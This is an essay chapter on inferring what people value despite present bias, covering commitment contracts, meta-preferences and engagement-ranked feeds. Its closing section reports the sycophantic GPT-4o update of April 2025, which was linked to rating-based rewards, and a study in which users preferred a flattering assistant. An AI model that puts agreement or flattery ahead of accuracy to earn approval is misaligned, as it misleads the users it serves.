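*Revising Commitments* reports an experiment in rural Malawi in which people could revise earlier decisions about when to receive money. People who had shown more present bias in a previous survey were more likely to move money towards the present, and so were people randomly assigned to revise closer to the first payment date. In the lottery experiments, it was reasonable to treat a revision as a correction, because people knew more the second time. In Malawi, some of the revisions were probably themselves lapses of self-control. An experiment on Ben would have the same problem, since he would defend the cigarette if he were holding it and disown it if he weren't.

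In *Time Consistency* (2015), at least half of the participants made the same choice in advance and on the day. For them, when a helper asks may matter much less than it does for Ben.

### The charge that the test assumes a rational inner agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioural economics pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this picture, a helper can correct the shell's errors to find out what the agent inside wants. They saw no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

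In their example, a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he might feel like cake when he sees cake first. This would not be an error of reasoning, since reasoning doesn't determine which dessert a person feels like. If so, there is no true preference for a helper to uncover. The same could be true of Ben, who may simply care about his health on Monday and about a cigarette on Tuesday.

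Bernheim and Rangel's ranking largely avoids the charge. As Bernheim emphasises in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, it defines welfare directly by choice and makes no claim about underlying objectives. If the customer sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, neither ranks above the other. The charge becomes relevant again when they exclude suspect choices, but they do so only because the person misunderstood the options. We can say that the visitor to London didn't see the car without assuming that he has complete and consistent preferences.

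Frankfurt's test doesn't require an inner agent of this kind either. The unwilling addict can side against one craving without having a settled ranking of everything else. Experiments can also leave open whether a person has a single answer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people left 37 per cent of their conflicts with the axioms unresolved. Some may have had no settled view, though others were probably tired. In a version where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, people left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last.

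The charge does count against tests that appeal to what someone would approve of under ideal conditions. Nobody can observe Ben when he is perfectly informed and calm. A helper who relies on that imaginary Ben has to make up Ben's answers, and will probably base them on the helper's own opinions. The defensible versions of the test ask an actual person a definite question and accept that the person may have no answer.

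### How the cases come out

Endorsement tests give different results for different smokers. Ann approves of smoking both in advance and on the spot, so it serves her values. Finn approves only until he learns how harmful it is. Clara wishes she had never become a smoker but, given that she is one, endorses carrying on. Ben's answer depends on when he is asked, and the test provides no way to determine which answer is right. The result is much clearer for the unwilling addict, because he opposes his craving even while he gives in to it.

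Sam is like the unwilling addict in this respect. Even after drinking much of the bottle, he says that it would be best to abstain, so the helper doesn't have to choose between what he thought earlier and what he thinks now. Under the test, his drinking is an error whether or not he could have stopped, though a helper would need to know whether he could have before deciding what to do. If his judgement had shifted during the evening, he would be in Ben's position.

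Procrastination shows why a helper can't just ask someone on several dates what he wants and go with the majority. In February, O'Donoghue and Rabin's worker would rather do seven hours of work on 1 April than eight on 15 April. On 1 April he wants to wait. On 15 April, facing eight hours, he wishes he had done the work earlier, so two of his three answers favour 1 April. But if he considers only what is still ahead of him on 15 April, he would wish he had done the work two weeks before even if it had taken twenty hours. His regret is as one-sided as his reluctance on 1 April, in the opposite direction. It is fairer to ask him while both dates are still to come, when he prefers 1 April. But a helper who asks in February has already accepted the long-run view, and can't treat the worker's answer as independent support for it.

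The endorsement test probably gives the wrong answer for Emily. She endorses staying in chemistry every time she thinks about it, so the test counts her restlessness as an obstacle to her values. It goes wrong for Huck in the same way. It is also wrong about the gay man who rejects his sexuality at twenty, since the old diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality was itself an endorsement test.

Better information could correct some of these verdicts. The young man might think differently if he knew that most gay men of his time went through the same phase, and so might Emily if she spent a month in another job. Huck already has this kind of information, since he knows Jim well and knows what will happen to Jim if he turns him in. But he lacks the conviction that one person can't be another's property. A helper could refuse to count Huck's answer until he has that conviction, but would then be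 applying the helper's own morality instead of Huck's.

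## What attempts to bind or change oneself conclude

It is easy to say in a survey that you disapprove of one of your own desires. Fewer people will give up money or comfort to do something about it, so an observer might trust their efforts more than their stated opinions. A smoker who pays a friend to take away tomorrow's cigarette shows a preference about his own later choice, as does a drinker who asks his sister to hide the wine or takes a drug to dull the craving. A helper who relies on such revealed meta-preferences treats a desire as an error if the person works against it.

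### Who would pay to lose a cigarette

A consistent planner would never pay to lose tomorrow's free cigarette, so the 0.28 that a sophisticated Ben would pay is good evidence that he isn't consistent. An observer can infer much less from a refusal to pay.

| | Most they would pay today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Ben | 0.28 | He expects to smoke it and would rather not |
| Naive Ben | 0 | He expects to refuse it |
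| Ann | 0 | She wants to smoke it |
| Finn | 0 | He wants to smoke it because he underestimates the harm |

If we judge by the rankings they made in advance and count the true harm, the cigarette makes naive Ben and Finn worse off and Ann better off. All three would turn down the restriction.

Even a sophisticated Ben may turn it down if his days vary. Suppose that on one day in ten, perhaps after a funeral, a cigarette would give him a pleasure of 12 instead of 7.6. Losing it would then cost him 4, while on the other days he would gain 0.4. The average is

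0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.04

so he leaves the cigarette where it is, although he knows he will usually smoke it against his present wishes. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment*, show that this problem is general. In one of their examples, a person decides once whether to exercise, and every level of effort between two limits is equally likely. If the effort outweighs the benefit at least a fifth of the time, nobody who believes their own beta to be 0.8 or more wants any kind of commitment contract.

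The size of the payment doesn't show which preference is the real one. With the cigarette in front of him, Ben would pay up to 2 to keep it, about seven times the 0.28 he would pay today to be rid of it. A helper who acts on the 0.28 is again siding with Ben's advance ranking, and the payment gives no new reason to do so. It does show that Ben foresees the conflict, so he won't be smoking out of ignorance about himself.

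### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in a large city in the American Midwest. They asked members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. Some members were also offered targets of 8 and 16 days. The conditional payment is never larger than the certain one, so a consistent person gains nothing by choosing it. Many members chose it anyway, and most researchers would have taken this as proof that people know their own weakness.

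Unusually, the experiment included a second set of contracts, which paid $80 only if the member went *less* often than the target.

| Target over four weeks | Chose to commit to at least this many visits | Chose to commit to fewer | Chose fewer, among those who had also chosen at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

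People who chose a contract to push themselves to exercise were also more likely than others to choose one to stop themselves exercising too much. Someone might want either contract, but no single wish explains signing up for both at the same target.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain why members chose "fewer" contracts. When Carrera and colleagues left out everyone who had failed a check on attention or understanding, the share choosing them fell only from 31 to 30 per cent. Members weren't confusing the two offers either, since those who expected to make many visits thought they would fail under the "fewer" contract and succeed under the other. More likely, people find such offers hard to value and err in both directions, or some of them like to say yes.

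Errors of this kind don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. Suppose only 5 per cent of people want a contract, and everyone chooses wrongly one time in ten. Then 4.5 per cent take it because they want it and 9.5 per cent take it by mistake, so most of the 14 per cent who take it don't want it.

Carrera and colleagues also tried making people more aware of their bias. A randomly chosen group saw a graph of their own past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Take-up of the contracts to exercise more was 8 percentage points lower in this group than among people who received no information, about 52 per cent of whom took up a contract. If the contracts mainly attracted people who knew their own weakness, the information should have increased take-up. Carrera and colleagues think members became less confident of reaching the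 target, and therefore less willing to risk the $80.

This makes it harder to treat signing a commitment contract as a sign of self-knowledge, and the problem may affect other research. Carrera and colleagues list 33 studies of commitment contracts, and only 17 mention any such alternative explanation. Average take-up of contracts with penalties was 47 per cent when people risked money the researchers had given them, and 22 per cent when they risked their own. Experience may also help. In an experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, data-entry workers who showed signs of time inconsistency were more likely to choose contracts, but only after repeated experience with them.

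People can also bind themselves for sensible reasons unrelated to temptation. Someone may lock up her savings to keep them from relatives. *Conquering the inner couch potato* reports laboratory tasks in which people could commit in advance to a larger reward that took more effort or a longer wait. A model in which people committed to increase their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they committed because they feared their willpower would fail.

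### Putting a price on changed behaviour

Carrera and colleagues had a better way to find out whether members wanted to change. They offered payments of $1 to $12 per visit, and asked members how often they would go at each rate and how large a fixed sum they would give up to get that rate.

Suppose a member expects to make 8 visits at the current rate. If the payment per visit rises by 10 cents, she will earn about 80 cents more, and if she is consistent, the rise is worth about that much to her. It might lead her to make an extra visit, but only on a day when she was almost indifferent about going, so that visit adds almost nothing to the value of the rise. If she would pay more than 80 cents for the rise, she must want something besides the money. Carrera and colleagues call the excess the behaviour change premium.

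For a rise of a whole dollar, the formula is approximately:

value of the rise = average expected visits + (1 − believed beta) × (b + p + 0.5) × extra visits

Here b is the later benefit of a visit, p is the payment before the rise, and believed beta is the present bias the member expects in her future self. The first term is the value of the rise to a consistent person. If the rise takes a member from 8 visits to 9, she earns an extra dollar on each of the 8 and gains about 50 cents on the ninth, for a total of about $8.50.

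The rest of the formula is the premium. The member expects her future self to go only when the effort is less than believed beta times the total of the benefit and the payment, so the rise produces a visit on a day when the effort is right at that limit. To her now, that visit is worth the full total, so she gains the difference between the total and the effort. If the payment rises from $1 to $2, b is $9.66 and she values the rise at $10, the premium is $1.50. Believed beta is then 1 − 1.50/11.16, or about 0.87.

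The average premium was $1.20 for each dollar added to the payment per visit. Members expected each added dollar to produce 0.67 extra visits, so they valued an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78. These figures leave out the first dollar, which members valued suspiciously highly. On average, they valued a payment of $1 a visit at $18.30, although they expected to earn only $12.92 from it. Even members who expected the first dollar not to change their attendance overpaid for it, which suggests that some people just like being offered an incentive.

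One of the main differences between the versions of the study is how they treat that first dollar. In their 2020 working paper, Carrera and colleagues summarised the value of an extra visit as $1.78 to $3.00, with the first dollar included in the higher figure. The version accepted for publication gives $1.78 in its summary and moves social pressure from the main model of people's errors to an appendix. Both versions report the same estimates of present bias and of the contracts' effects.

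The premium changed with information as a measure of self-knowledge should. It averaged $0.66 among members who had received no information, and the more effective version of the information raised it by $1.36. However, it only works for groups. A member may overvalue one incentive and undervalue the next, and about a third of the individual estimates were negative, as if people wanted to exercise less. These errors tend to cancel out in a group average, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about one person.

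### What happened to the people who signed

Without payment, members expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks and actually made 7.2. From their forecasts, their attendance and what they would pay for incentives, Carrera and colleagues estimated an average beta of 0.55 and an average believed beta of 0.84. Members therefore foresaw only about a third of their bias (0.16 out of 0.45). Those who chose the 12-visit contract had similar estimates, with a beta of 0.50 and a believed beta of 0.81.

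Carrera and colleagues gave the contract to a random group, which included people who had turned it down. It added about 3.5 gym visits for those who had wanted it and about 4 for those who hadn't. But 35 per cent of those who had wanted it missed the target and lost the $80. They estimate that the contracts left the people who chose them worse off on average, by $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16.

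These estimates measure welfare by people's long-run ranking. Someone could reject that measure, but it is also the ranking people have when they sign, with all the effort still ahead of them. The contract was a bad deal by the same standard that made it attractive, and the error was in their forecasts.

Paying everyone $1.90 a visit would have increased average attendance as much as offering the 12-visit contract did. The estimated gain, excluding money that only changes hands, was $4.39 per member for the payment and $1.21 for the contract. A contract affects only those who sign it, and it motivates them most in the last few days, when they are rushing to reach the target.

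The results come from one gym and one kind of contract, and larger stakes might lead people to choose more carefully. The calculations seem sound, since Brodeur reran Carrera and colleagues' analysis in 2024 and confirmed the main results.

### Penalties that are too small

Knowing only part of one's bias can be worse than knowing none of it. Suppose Ben can choose a penalty to pay on the spot if he smokes tomorrow's free cigarette. His true beta is 0.7, so when the cigarette comes, smoking it will seem better than refusing by 2 (7.6 − 5.6). The table shows what he does if he believes his beta is 1, 0.9 or 0.7.

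| Beta that Ben believes he has | How strongly he expects to want it | Penalty he chooses | What happens | Result by his advance ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all | None | He smokes | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | He smokes and pays | −0.9 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.1 | He abstains | 0 |

Only the half-aware Ben pays a penalty, and he ends up worst off. An observer who saw him sign the contract would rightly conclude that he wanted to abstain, but offering him more contracts like it would make things worse.

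John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found what looks like the same pattern among low-income people in the Philippines. A bank offered a random group an account that committed them to regular savings instalments, with a plan and a penalty for breaking it that they chose themselves. The offer greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money.

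John's explanation is that many people chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. People who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to open an account, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. If this is right, the people who understand themselves best may be missing from a list of account holders.

### Smokers, drivers and phone users

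In another experiment in the Philippines, described in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account. Those who accepted deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Of the smokers offered the account, 11 per cent accepted. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months.

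If the offer made no difference to people who refused it, about 27 of every 100 who signed passed because of the account. That is a large effect for an addiction treatment. But according to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the money rather than from the deposit collectors who visited some smokers. Giné and colleagues disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online.

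In the same trial, the researchers offered other smokers free cards with pictures meant to discourage smoking, and over 99 per cent took them. A year later, fewer than half remembered the cards and knew where they had put them, and the cards had no effect on quitting. Accepting a card is weak evidence of a wish to quit because the card is free. Depositing one's own money is much stronger evidence, but an observer still can't tell whether the 89 per cent who refused to do so wanted to quit. They may include people like Ann, people like naive Ben and people who wanted to quit but couldn't spare the money.

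According to *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy*, people may use the damage that smoking does to their image, as well as money, as a penalty to influence their later behaviour. A smoker who tells his colleagues he has quit may be risking embarrassment to keep himself from starting again, but he may also just be proud of quitting.

Frank Schilbach's experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India, *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), gives better evidence that people know what they are choosing. Drivers could choose between an unconditional payment and one that required them to arrive at the study office sober. The share who chose the sobriety condition ranged from 31 to 55 per cent, and most drivers were willing to give up substantial sums for it at some point in the three weeks. Demand did not fall much when the condition cost money. In Augenblick,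 Niederle and Sprenger's experiment on work, by contrast, 59 per cent of participants accepted a restriction when it was free, but demand fell sharply at a small price.

The payments reduced daytime drinking but left total drinking unchanged. The drivers paid to be sober at certain hours, and many of them may have been content to drink in the evening. Their choice therefore doesn't show that they didn't value alcohol, and it wouldn't by itself justify a helper in keeping them from drinking altogether.

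Phone limits are easier to study because people can set them every day. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 American adults an app that recorded their phone use, and let a random group set daily limits for particular apps, starting the next day. The limits reduced use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent over twelve weeks, even though nobody was paid to set them. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

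A limit is an advance choice about quantity, so an observer can learn more from it than from a contract with a single target. Someone who limits herself to forty minutes a day has shown that she objects to the second hour but probably not to the first ten minutes. The 31 per cent figure, however, comes from a model in which the wish to use the phone less is the person's own and the momentary urge to use it is the problem.

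### Taking a drug in order to want less

Disulfiram, an old treatment for alcoholism, makes people ill if they drink, so taking it resembles signing a contract with a penalty. Other drugs change the desire itself. Naltrexone reduces the pleasure of drinking and the craving for it, and varenicline does much the same for smoking. A smoker who takes varenicline shows that she wants to crave cigarettes less, but she may have no present bias.

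Clara, for whom smoking for good (−5) is better than quitting (−6), would take it too. Suppose a course of tablets makes her first year without cigarettes worth −4. She now prefers to quit, and would pay up to 1 for the tablets. Taking them shows that she valued cigarettes mostly as a way to avoid withdrawal. That may be all that matters to a helper, who is right to offer Clara the tablets but would be wrong to take her cigarettes away.

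How people choose to take a drug may reveal more than whether they take it. Naltrexone comes as a daily tablet or a monthly injection. A drinker on the tablets can skip one on the morning of a party, but he can't undo an injection for weeks. If he chooses the injection because he expects to skip tablets, he is binding himself as well as treating his craving. But he may only dislike remembering a daily tablet, so an observer would have to ask him why he chose the injection.

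The reason for taking a drug matters especially with semaglutide, because people take it for diabetes and weight loss. In a trial published in 2025, Hendershot and colleagues gave weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. Over nine weeks, those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days. None of the participants was seeking treatment for drinking, so their joining the trial was little evidence that they wanted to be rid of the craving.

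Someone who takes semaglutide to lose weight may find that she no longer cares for wine. Starting the drug showed nothing about her attitude to wine, and continuing shows little more, because she still wants to lose weight. We would learn more if she kept taking the drug after reaching her target weight because she preferred not to crave wine, or stopped taking it because she missed enjoying wine with friends.

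Her satisfaction afterwards is also hard to interpret. If a drug removes a desire, she usually won't miss it, whether it was a love of music or a craving for heroin. Better evidence would be a choice to resume treatment during a break from it, when her craving has returned and she has experienced both states.

### Letting people define their own biases

Armstrong has proposed a definition of bias that makes use of meta-preferences. The observer starts with a reward function that fits the person's choices and then subtracts a correction:

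R = R_revealed − B

The term B contains only what the person's own higher-order preferences mark as a bias. Some of these preferences are against being influenced by something, such as prejudice or worry. Others are for one's decisions to have a certain property, such as consistency over time. If Ben objects to the extra weight he gives the present, beta goes into B. If someone puts off his work and doesn't object to this at any level, he has no bias, even if his habits look odd to the observer.

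The definition does not depend on the observer's opinion of smoking, which is an advantage over a population prior. It also allows for people who object to their own rules. Armstrong retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waitress told him there was also cherry. Most people would rather not decide like that. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, breaks the same rule against letting an unchosen option change the choice, since he would have taken a different slice if the largest had not been there. He would probably defend his choice, and in doing so express a preference about when the rule should apply.

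In Armstrong's version, the higher-order preference takes precedence whenever two levels conflict. He admits this is crude. Someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if it means losing her imagination, and an observer would need some way to weigh the two, which Armstrong does not supply.

A deeper difficulty is finding out what the higher-order preferences are. The observer has to infer them from what people say and do, and people make mistakes at this level too. Armstrong accepts that people know their own meta-preferences imperfectly, and that a questioner can influence the answers by choosing the questions. To limit this influence, he suggests relying on behaviour from before the observer arrived, such as the person's choices over the past year.

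Using old behaviour prevents manipulation but not error. A gym member who signed contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less has not revealed two opposite meta-preferences. To interpret her signatures, an observer needs another planner, a theory of how people's wishes about themselves lead them to sign, including how overconfident they are and how readily they say yes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything a person does, including signing contracts, so any set of meta-preferences fits her signatures with a suitable planner. Appealing to her preferences about her meta-preferences would raise the same problem.

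The evidence is still useful despite the regress. People make different errors in different situations, and few of the things that lead someone to misjudge a contract also lead him to smoke. If Ben says he would rather not smoke, pays to avoid it, renews the arrangement after seeing how it works and sets a penalty large enough to matter, it is hard to explain all of this as confusion. An observer still has to assume that these acts didn't all come from the same error. That assumption is reasonable if the suspected source of error is a craving that comes and goes, but much less so if it is a belief that the person has held since childhood and brings to everything he does.

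### Verdicts on the cases

Attempts at self-control can identify some smokers whose smoking doesn't fit the rankings they made in advance. A sophisticated Ben who pays for a restriction is one of them, unless he is only trying to please whoever offers it. If he refuses, the test is inconclusive, and it can't distinguish naive Ben from Ann or Finn. Clara will take the tablets but never sign up for a penalty, which suggests that she is a consistent planner. Given the chance, the unwilling addict will accept a drug that removes his craving, while the willing addict will refuse it. The wanton has no reason to accept or refuse it for the sake of his will, so this test is as uninformative about him as the endorsement test was.

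Testing whether people will bind themselves often misses procrastination, because many people who put things off expect to do better next time. Dora would pay to commit herself to a gym session if she were sophisticated, but not if she were naive. In Ariely and Wertenbroch's 2002 study of deadlines, 73 per cent of students accepted restrictions that put them at risk of losing marks for late work. But a student who refuses an early deadline may have good reason to keep her time flexible, as Heidhues and Strack's model, in which circumstances change from day to day, implies. The strongest evidence would be someone who sets herself a deadline, experiences its effects and then sets another.

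How to interpret Sam's drinking depends on what he did before he opened the bottle. If he asked his sister to take the wine away, he acted on his judgement, and his drinking looks like an error by his own standards. Planning ahead also shows that he has some control between episodes, even if he has none once he starts to drink. Having done nothing hardly counts against his sincerity, since he may have expected to resist, or thought that keeping his wine locked up was a poor way to live.

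The test does badly when the effort rests on a mistaken judgement. Emily might block every distracting website and pay a tutor to keep her studying chemistry. The harder she tried, the more confident an observer would become that she valued chemistry. But her effort would only show how firmly she held the belief that was making her unhappy.

Huck writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is. He couldn't have taken the letter back after sending it, so writing it looks like an attempt to bind himself. Then he thinks about Jim and tears it up. An observer who takes either act as Huck's meta-preference will treat the other as a lapse. Both are deliberate acts concerning what he will do about Jim, and the idea of a revealed meta-preference doesn't settle which one to follow.

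The gay man who rejects his sexuality is the worst case for this test. In the twentieth century, some gay men sought treatment to make them heterosexual, and a number of them endured electric shocks or drugs that made them vomit. If a helper measured the strength of a meta-preference by what someone would pay or suffer for it, he would have taken this as overwhelming evidence that the desire was an error and helped with the treatment. But many of the men had learned from the people around them that they ought to want the change, and that pressure could explain their effort as easily as it explained their stated wish to change.

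## Feeds and chat assistants that learn from use

Companies that run social media feeds and chat assistants also have to work out what people value, but they rarely see anyone pay for a restriction. They mostly see what users click on, how long they stay and which replies they like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten ways a user might engage with each one, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. All ten are spot choices, so a company that used the same method to sell cigarettes would offer Ann and Ben the same number.

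### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may want more chips, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. Even a well-meaning host or platform can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform cares only about its users' benefit, so greed doesn't cause the problem in their model.

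Their user has a reflective part and an impulsive part. The reflective part decides whether to open the app, and benefits from each item until it has had enough. The impulsive part reacts only to the latest item. If that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective part can decide to leave. They call this quality of the content moreishness. On average:

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + m / (1 − m)

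benefit = (v − w) / (1 − q) − w × m / (1 − m)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more, and m is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive part. An item is worth v to the reflective part while that part is still interested, and the time the item takes would be worth w elsewhere. The first term in each line covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the extra items she views after she has had enough. If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

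Suppose Gwen watches short videos. Each is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. The table shows her average session on four versions of the feed.

| Feed | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Videos she watches | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 5 | 6 | None, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

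Gwen watches nine videos on each feed, but she benefits nine times as much from the more interesting one as from the more moreish one. If a platform kept making the feed more moreish, her viewing would rise to almost ten videos and then drop suddenly to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the feed that maximizes use leaves the user with no benefit. They think this may explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

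Moreishness can also come with something the user values. Suppose v is 2 when m is 0, 2.4 when m is 0.5, and 2.64 when m is 0.8. Gwen then watches five, six and nine videos, and her benefit is 5, 6 and 4.2. Her use is a good guide to her benefit over the first part of that range, but not over the rest.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective part's preferences as the user's own, so which ranking to follow is decided in advance. The model also assumes that Gwen knows how much she usually gets from a session. If she were naive and expected to stop after five videos, she would keep opening the most moreish feed and lose 1 each time. The model does not include a stock of past use, so it describes overuse better than addiction.

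### What a designer would need to observe

Session lengths can't distinguish Gwen's two nine-video feeds, so a designer needs other evidence, such as users' ratings after a session of how worthwhile it was. In the model, as sessions get longer, the benefit eventually falls if m is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater than m. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a small survey may be enough to show whether the designer can trust clicks for a given kind of content.

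A designer could also ask Gwen how many videos she meant to watch. On the more moreish feed, she would watch nine and say she had meant to watch five. But trying to close that gap completely would be a mistake. People who never open the app have no gap, and in the case where moreish videos were also more valuable, Gwen did best when she watched one more than she meant to.

Some behaviour is informative too. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect and leave, so if many leave at each break, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay reduces that chance, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences depend on the designer's beliefs about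 how breaks and autoplay affect people, which can't be learned from the data.

An earlier paper, Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018), tried to infer both the impulsive and deliberate parts of a person from detailed behaviour. It gives each part its own reward function. For example, the impulsive system gets 1 from a doughnut and 0 from a kale smoothie, while the deliberate system gets −1 and 1. The deliberate system chooses, but overruling the impulsive one takes effort, which reduces the value of the choice by k for each unit of reward the impulsive system loses. Eating the doughnut now is therefore worth −1 and drinking the smoothie is worth 1 − k, so the person eats the doughnut if k is above 2.

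Choosing well is easier for tomorrow's snack than for today's, because the impulsive system discounts the future more steeply than the deliberate one. If a day's delay multiplies rewards by 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, the person picks kale for tomorrow as long as k is below 3.3. Someone whose k is 3 would order kale for tomorrow but eat a doughnut today, as Ben might.

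Peysakhovich then simulated such people walking around a grid with both snacks. Those who started far away took a detour around the doughnut to reach the kale, but those who started close to the doughnut ate it. A program that assumed a rational walker inferred that they liked doughnuts, even with 50 walks from every starting point and the correct discount rates. Programs with the correct two-system model inferred that only the impulsive system liked doughnuts. But a program that wrongly assumed the impulsive system doesn't foresee being overruled made the same mistake as the one that assumed a rational walker.

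The experiment can't show that people have two systems, because the simulated walkers were given two. Peysakhovich also has to assume that the deliberate system's reward function is the person's true one. A feed usually collects less informative evidence than a detour around a doughnut, because scrolling from one video to the next leaves no similar sign of a temptation the user tried to avoid.

### Asking users about their own feeds

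Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

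They rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, although Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. They rated the political tweets that the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

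This is evidence that engagement overstates how much people value political tweets. It is weaker evidence that reading them is a mistake, because people may reasonably want to know about things they wish weren't happening. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is different from scrolling.

If people approve of their own prejudices, a feed that follows what they endorse will serve those prejudices, just as a helper who trusted Huck's conscience would have helped him turn Jim in. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the top ten contained less anger and hostility, mostly because there were fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

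### Return visits and habits

A user who regrets a session might not come back, so returning could be a better sign of benefit than staying. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, built a method on this idea. They assume that each session makes a return visit more likely in two ways. After a time t, the session adds this much to the rate at which the user returns:

a1 × b1 × e^(−b1 × t) + a2 × b2 × e^(−b2 × t)

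The amount a1 depends on how moreish the session was, and a2 on how much the user benefited. The impulsive effect fades at rate b1 and the beneficial effect at rate b2, where b1 is assumed to be larger. In the main simulations, b1 was 4 and b2 was 1, so the impulsive effect halved in about 0.17 units of time and the beneficial effect in about 0.69. Visits soon after a session may therefore come from impulse, while a lasting increase in visits suggests a benefit.

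Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, enough data on visits would identify both effects. In their simulations, choosing items by estimated benefit gave the user the most benefit possible. Choosing them by moreishness and benefit combined gave about half as much, even when the two were only slightly opposed. But the simulated visits came from the same model that the method uses, so the results show only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The method has not yet been tested on real users.

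The method depends on impulse fading faster than benefit. When Agarwal and colleagues set the two to fade at the same speed, they could no longer tell which items benefited the user and which were merely moreish. The method could do even worse with a habit-forming product if the pull of the habit outlasts the benefit of a session. Clara, for example, returns to cigarettes every year because abstaining has become unpleasant, and it stays unpleasant for as long as her stock of past use lasts. An analyst who attributes the slower effect to benefit would then mistake habit for benefit and benefit for impulse. Agarwal and colleagues state that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour.

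Return visits can also understate how much a user benefits. Someone who gets a clear answer to a question about her taxes may have no reason to come back for a year.

### Chat assistants and users' ratings

Many chat assistants let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can train an assistant to produce replies that people rate highly, but people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

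On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, explains that the update combined several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small user trial looked positive, and OpenAI went ahead. The account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

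In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants each had short conversations with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third or so expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

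These participants had tried the alternatives, so they knew what else was available. People also value feeling understood. The choice is more doubtful if the longer-term effect in the paper's title is real, because a participant who picks an assistant after one short conversation can't have felt that effect yet.

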